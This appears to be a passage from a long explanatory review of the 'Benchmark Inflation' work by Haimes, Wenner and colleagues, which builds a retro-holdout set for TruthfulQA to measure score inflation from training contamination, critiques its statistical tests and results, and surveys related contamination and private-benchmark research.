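To rule out those explanations, the team had to show that the new questions could have come from TruthfulQA. They tried several checks over the weekend, but the results were weak.

One check used a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The team split each set in half at random, averaged the embeddings in each half, and measured how similar the averages were, with 1 as a perfect match. Two halves of TruthfulQA scored 0.90. The generated questions scored lower against TruthfulQA, at 0.79, and the handwritten ones lower still, at 0.70. The handwritten set's lower score is partly due to its size, because an average over a dozen questions is noisy. The team conceded that the method "isn't too principled" and that a difference in topic could also lower the scores.

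They also plotted the embeddings of TruthfulQA and the generated set in two dimensions and saw no difference by eye. They did not report such a plot for the handwritten set, which was the one with the gap.

For another check, they wrote a quiz with 14 groups of three questions, two from TruthfulQA and one new. The task was to read ten TruthfulQA examples and then find the new question in each group. The quiz was meant for both people and models, but the report gives a result only for GPT-4, which got seven out of 14. The authors considered this result promising.

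However, blind guessing would find the new question one time in three, or in between four and five of the fourteen groups on average. It would have about a 15% chance of getting seven or more right, so the result is also poor evidence that GPT-4 could tell the questions apart. Fourteen groups were too few to support either conclusion.

A comparison like this can also miss some gaming altogether. According to a comment under *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a later post that criticised the benchmark as open to simple heuristics, about 60% of the benchmark's questions have English Wikipedia as their source. The hackathon report mentions training on the benchmark's original sources as one possible cause of implicit gaming, but the team also took many of its handwritten questions from Wikipedia. A model that had memorised the relevant articles would do well on both sets, so its scores would show no gap.

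### First place and the next step

The entry won first place in the hackathon, according to the notes to the first Into AI Safety episode about the event, in which Haimes introduces the recordings of the team's meetings. The prize seems deserved for a weekend's work, since the team had a good question, working code and an idea that others could reuse on almost any benchmark, although the evidence about GPT-4 was the weakest part of the entry.

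Haimes and colleagues also proposed a good way to check the method, which was to train a model on TruthfulQA on purpose and see whether its score dropped on the new questions. Until someone ran this check, nobody knew whether the method could detect gaming even when it had certainly happened. They also wanted more questions, better similarity measures and tests of more models, including those on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

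Haimes and Wenner continued the project with new co-authors, including Esben Kran and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who had helped organise the hackathon. In the slides for a 2024 talk on the resulting paper, Haimes and colleagues thank Rigg and Philippon as members of the original team.

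## The benchmark inflation paper with Apart Research

After the hackathon, Haimes and Wenner had only 24 handwritten questions and little evidence that these matched TruthfulQA. They spent the following months working on both problems and were equal first authors of *Benchmark Inflation*, a preprint dated September 2024 that went online in October. Their co-authors were Kunvar Thaman, Vassil Tashev, Clement Neo, Kran and Hoelscher-Obermaier, who is listed as Jason Schreiber. The preprint also credits Nora Petrova with helping on the first batch of questions and Leah Selman with helping to revise them.

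Two workshops accepted short versions of the paper in 2024, one on data-centric machine learning at the ICML conference and one on data contamination at ACL. Both acceptances were non-archival, so the team could still publish the full paper elsewhere. According to the slides for their talk that year, Haimes and colleagues were waiting for reviews from the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, another large conference. I found no record of the decision. In his résumé of February 2025, Haimes counts six workshop acceptances among the projects he managed in 2024 and doesn't mention a NeurIPS paper. The omission hints that the paper was rejected or withdrawn, but he doesn't list the workshop papers by title either.

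In the abstract for the ICML workshop, Haimes and colleagues reported on 16 models, with scores inflated by up to 10 percentage points. In the preprint, they reported on 20 models, with inflation of up to 16 points. They also renamed the dataset from Retro-TruthfulQA to Retro-Misconceptions, which is more accurate because the dataset covers only one category of TruthfulQA.

### Writing the new questions

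The team called its new dataset a retro-holdout. It had to look like a random share of TruthfulQA that the benchmark's creators might have kept back. Haimes and colleagues recommend basing each new question on a randomly drawn original and matching its topic, sentence structure and number of options. They also note that many of the original questions begin with "What happens if", that the United States comes up far more than any other country, and that "I have no comment" is nearly always the right answer when it is an option. The new dataset should even contain mistakes similar to those in the original, and nothing that became known only after TruthfulQA's release.

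The team used no language model to write the questions. At the hackathon, GPT-4 had written the larger of the two sets and then did suspiciously well on it. Later evidence supports the team's caution. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models to repair badly written TruthfulQA questions, and each model introduced new errors into more than half of them.

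The team also left out part of the category. TruthfulQA had tested many of its questions on a version of GPT-3 and dropped those the model answered correctly. Imitating the questions it kept after this test would have required the same version of GPT-3, which is no longer available, so the new set imitates only the questions that were not filtered this way.

The first version failed the team's own tests, so they kept revising it. One of their tools highlighted the words a classifier used to tell new questions from old, but it often highlighted full stops. The team then compared word frequencies directly, which worked better.

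### Four tests for a common origin

The new set would count as a retro-holdout only if none of four tests rejected a common origin at the 5% level.

The first test compares the difficulty of the two sets. The team used three models that it says were trained on data older than TruthfulQA. These models could not have seen either set, so they should score about equally on both if the sets are equally hard.

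For the second test, the team trained BERT, a small language model, to tell old questions from new ones. They trained it on four fifths of the data, had it classify the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. If the two sets match, BERT should be right about half the time.

For the third test, the team repeated the hackathon's quiz with people. They hired 23 annotators online and gave each one ten labelled examples from each set, followed by ten groups of three questions. GPT-4o did a version of the same task.

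The last test compares sentence embeddings, a method the team had also tried at the hackathon. Two TruthfulQA questions about what makes humans unique have a similarity of 0.76, while a question about brain plasticity and one about Steve Jobs have a similarity of about −0.04. The team averaged the similarity over all pairs within each set. They then pooled the two sets, split the pool at random 10,000 times, and checked where the real averages fell among the random ones. To pass, both real averages had to fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

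| Test | Result | Expected from a true holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty gap, GPT-NeoX 20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 |
| Difficulty gap, Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 |
| Difficulty gap, Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| BERT's accuracy | 53.7% | 50% |
| New questions found by people | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| New questions found by GPT-4o | 28.0% | 33.3% |
| Embedding position, TruthfulQA | 6.7% | 5% to 95% |
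| Embedding position, new set | 93.5% | 5% to 95% |

The set passed every test, but the embedding test was close. The reported margins of error, nearly two points each, are wide enough to put both figures across the threshold. With 10,000 random splits, though, the margins should be well under one point, so the set probably did pass. The test is also a bit stricter than it looks, because it rejects 5% at each end.

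The human test is the most convincing of the four. The annotators identified 72 of 230 new questions, slightly fewer than blind guessing would, and a success rate near 40% would have failed the set. This test is a big improvement on the hackathon's quiz, which had only 14 groups. The BERT test is weaker. Judging by its p-value of 47.4%, it covered about a hundred questions from both sets together, and at that size BERT could have been right almost 60% of the time without failing the set.

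### The argument from a gap to gaming

In an appendix, Haimes and colleagues explain formally why a gap between the two scores would show exposure to the benchmark.

1. Treat the public questions as independent draws from a distribution *D*ₚ, and the new questions as independent draws from a distribution *D*ₕ.
2. Suppose that *D*ₚ = *D*ₕ. A model then has a single true accuracy, *a*, on questions of this kind.
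3. If neither set influenced the model, its public score lies within some margin *u*ₚ of *a* with 99.5% confidence, and its score on the new set lies within *u*ₕ of *a* with the same confidence.
4. Each statement fails at most 0.5% of the time, so both hold with at least 99% confidence. In that case the two scores differ by at most *u*ₚ + *u*ₕ.
5. If the difference is larger, the public questions must have influenced the model, directly or indirectly.

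This bound is too loose for small datasets. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, each margin is about 11 points, so only a gap above 22 points would count. The paper describes it as a basic bound and uses Fisher's exact test, which is more sensitive, for the actual models.

The second step is the weak point. The argument holds only if the two distributions are equal, and tests that find no difference don't prove that. The new questions also weren't independent draws, because the authors modelled them on existing ones and revised them until they passed.

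### Results for twenty models

Benchmark inflation is a model's score on the public questions minus its score on the new ones. Haimes and colleagues found it both in models available only through a company's servers, including GPT and Claude, and in freely downloadable ones such as Mistral, Gemma and Phi-2. All the experiments, including the intermediate ones, cost less than $1,000 in computing.

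For three models, the team could compare inflation with earlier evidence of memorisation. Deng and colleagues had hidden one wrong option in each TruthfulQA question and asked models to fill it in. A model that reproduces the exact wording was almost certainly trained on the question.

| Model | Inflation | Hidden options reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.1 points | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 11.1 points | 12% |
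| Mistral 7B | 8.5 points | 15% |

All three models had seen some of the benchmark, which supports the paper's main claim. But if memorisation caused the inflation, one would expect the model that reproduced the most options to have the largest gap, and it had the smallest. The paper notes this and reasonably says that three models are too few for a conclusion.

Not every model had inflated scores. In the workshop version, Haimes and colleagues write that "several" models did worse on the new questions, and their chart runs from −25 to +15 points, so some may have done better. Testing twenty models at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average even if none had inflated scores. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions. If the new set happened to be harder, most would show a gap.

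### Why the conclusion changed after the hackathon

At the hackathon, the team concluded that GPT-4 did not appear to have gamed TruthfulQA. The later preprint describes evaluation gaming as "undeniably occurring" and includes GPT-4 among its examples.

The conclusion about GPT-4 changed more than the data did. In 2023, GPT-4 showed an 18-point gap on the handwritten questions, larger than the 11.1 points in the preprint. By 2024 the team had dropped the generated questions, on which GPT-4 had shown no gap, and had four tests to support the handwritten ones.

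The only real reversal was in GPT-3.5's results. At the hackathon, its scores on the public and handwritten questions were only one point apart, but in the preprint they were 13.1 points apart. Unless OpenAI had changed the model in between, the change must come from the choice of questions or the way the team scored the answers. Both had changed, since for the preprint the team used only part of the public category and asked each question repeatedly with the options in a different order. Either way, if the gap can move by 12 points, the two sets of questions need to be well matched.

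### Could the new questions simply be harder?

This is the main objection to the paper, and the difficulty test doesn't fully answer it.

All three older models are weak, so the test has the same limitation as the hackathon's calibration. Haimes and colleagues illustrate this themselves with a primary school pupil who takes two maths tests. One covers every school year, and the other skips from the middle years to university. The pupil gets about the same score on both, although the second test is much harder for anyone older.

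The team responded by strengthening the old models. They added five sample questions to the prompt, used a prompt from the TruthfulQA paper that encourages careful answers, or let the model choose more than one option. The scores still matched. This helps, but letting a model choose several options raises its score without teaching it anything, and none of these changes makes Davinci-002 as capable as GPT-4. The margins for the two OpenAI models, at seven and eight points, are also more than half as large as the inflation measured for GPT-3.5. GPT-NeoX has a much smaller margin, but it nearly equals the variation the team found when rerunning that model on TruthfulQA, so it probably doesn't account for chance differences in which questions the sets contain.

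The new questions may also be harder because TruthfulQA came first and could cover the most popular misconceptions, which the new set had to avoid repeating. If TruthfulQA used up the best-known ones, the new questions would be about more obscure beliefs. GPT-4 could then do better on the public set just because the web discusses those misconceptions more, while a model that mostly guesses would score the same on both. Modelling each new question on a random old one reduces this problem, but the new misconceptions could still be more obscure.

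Revising the questions until they passed also weakens the tests, and it resembles the gaming that the paper is about. A fresh test not used in the revisions would guard against this. It would also have helped to train a model on TruthfulQA on purpose and check that the gap appears, as proposed at the hackathon, but the preprint doesn't report this experiment.

Haimes and colleagues defend covering a single category by saying that one clear case is enough to show that gaming happens, so they preferred to rule out other explanations before adding benchmarks. They concede that they can't guarantee the method works elsewhere. This is a fair defence of the claim that gaming occurs, but it doesn't support their broader statement that developers "*will* game evaluations" without meaningful oversight. On their poster, they called the results preliminary, which fits the evidence better than "undeniably".

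### The comparison with GSM1k

Another group had a similar idea at the same time. Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic. In the May 2024 version of their paper, they reported accuracy drops of up to 13%, mostly among freely downloadable models. Models available only through company servers did better, whereas Haimes and colleagues found inflation in both types of model.

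Zhang and colleagues had published only 50 of their problems. Haimes and colleagues ran these through their own tests, and the problems failed two. In the embedding test, the figures were 3.0% for GSM8k and 98.7% for the new problems, both outside the permitted range. In the other, BERT could tell the sets apart slightly better than chance. Haimes and colleagues take this as a sign of how strict their standard is.

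The comparison is slightly unfair, because Zhang and colleagues had not revised their problems to pass these tests. Failing them also doesn't show that GSM1k is harder than GSM8k, since two problems can differ in wording and need the same arithmetic. GSM1k also has a clear advantage in size. The GSM1k paper is in the NeurIPS (2024) programme for the same track to which Haimes and colleagues had submitted theirs.

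### Contamination research since 2024

Parts of Retro-Misconceptions went online in January 2024, so Haimes and colleagues say it is reliable only for models whose training data ends before then. A newer model may have memorised both sets, which would hide the inflation, so the dataset is of little use for 2026 models.

Researchers still disagree about how much contamination matters. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues dispute the assumption that a small amount of it makes a benchmark invalid. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and showed them test examples up to 144 times. Their work is a reason to measure the gap directly, as Haimes and colleagues did, rather than infer inflation from contamination alone. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study a subtler kind of contamination, in which the training data contains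 a test question's meaning in different words. A retro-holdout could miss this if paraphrases of the old and new questions were equally common in the training data.

The most relevant later evidence on TruthfulQA comes from Balepur and colleagues, who found 47% of its questions online, word for word or nearly so. Ten recent models averaged 76% on those questions and 78% on the rest, so they did not score higher on the questions found online. The models may well have seen the other questions too, because the whole benchmark is public and the search missed many copies that people could find. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the 2024 paper.

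Balepur and colleagues also found that models averaged 77% on TruthfulQA questions that broke at least two rules of good question writing, and 93% on the others. That difference is as large as the biggest inflation in the 2024 paper, although very few questions broke fewer than two rules. It shows why the advice to copy the original's mistakes was sensible, and how easily a small mismatch in quality could be mistaken for gaming.

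### Keeping some questions private

Haimes and colleagues would prefer retro-holdouts to be unnecessary. They suggest that benchmark creators keep some questions private, regularly compare scores on the public and private questions, and retire the benchmark once the gap is statistically significant. They admit that this is a lot of work for the creators and that no platform makes it easy.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult questions, does something similar. It turns thousands of late submissions, received after its release, into a second private set, and describes them as similar in difficulty and quality to the first questions. But people wrote them after the release, so that similarity would need to be tested, which is the same problem Haimes and Wenner face.

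Keeping benchmarks private also has limits. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks to see which had become saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close for the benchmark to rank them. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. This is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 were private and a benchmark can also saturate because models have become good at the task. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend rotating hidden questions and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark, which is close to the 2024 advice.

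In a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), making all the tests private consistently widened the gap that gaming produces for three of the simulated benchmarks. This happened when the private tests rewarded a different mix of skills from the public ones, and the consistent effect disappeared when both rewarded the same mix. The result supports the most demanding part of Haimes and Wenner's method, the requirement that hidden questions match the public ones, although the simulation does not show whether any real benchmark has this problem.

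A web search for later work by Wenner found nothing, which leaves the 2024 preprint as his most recent known publication.
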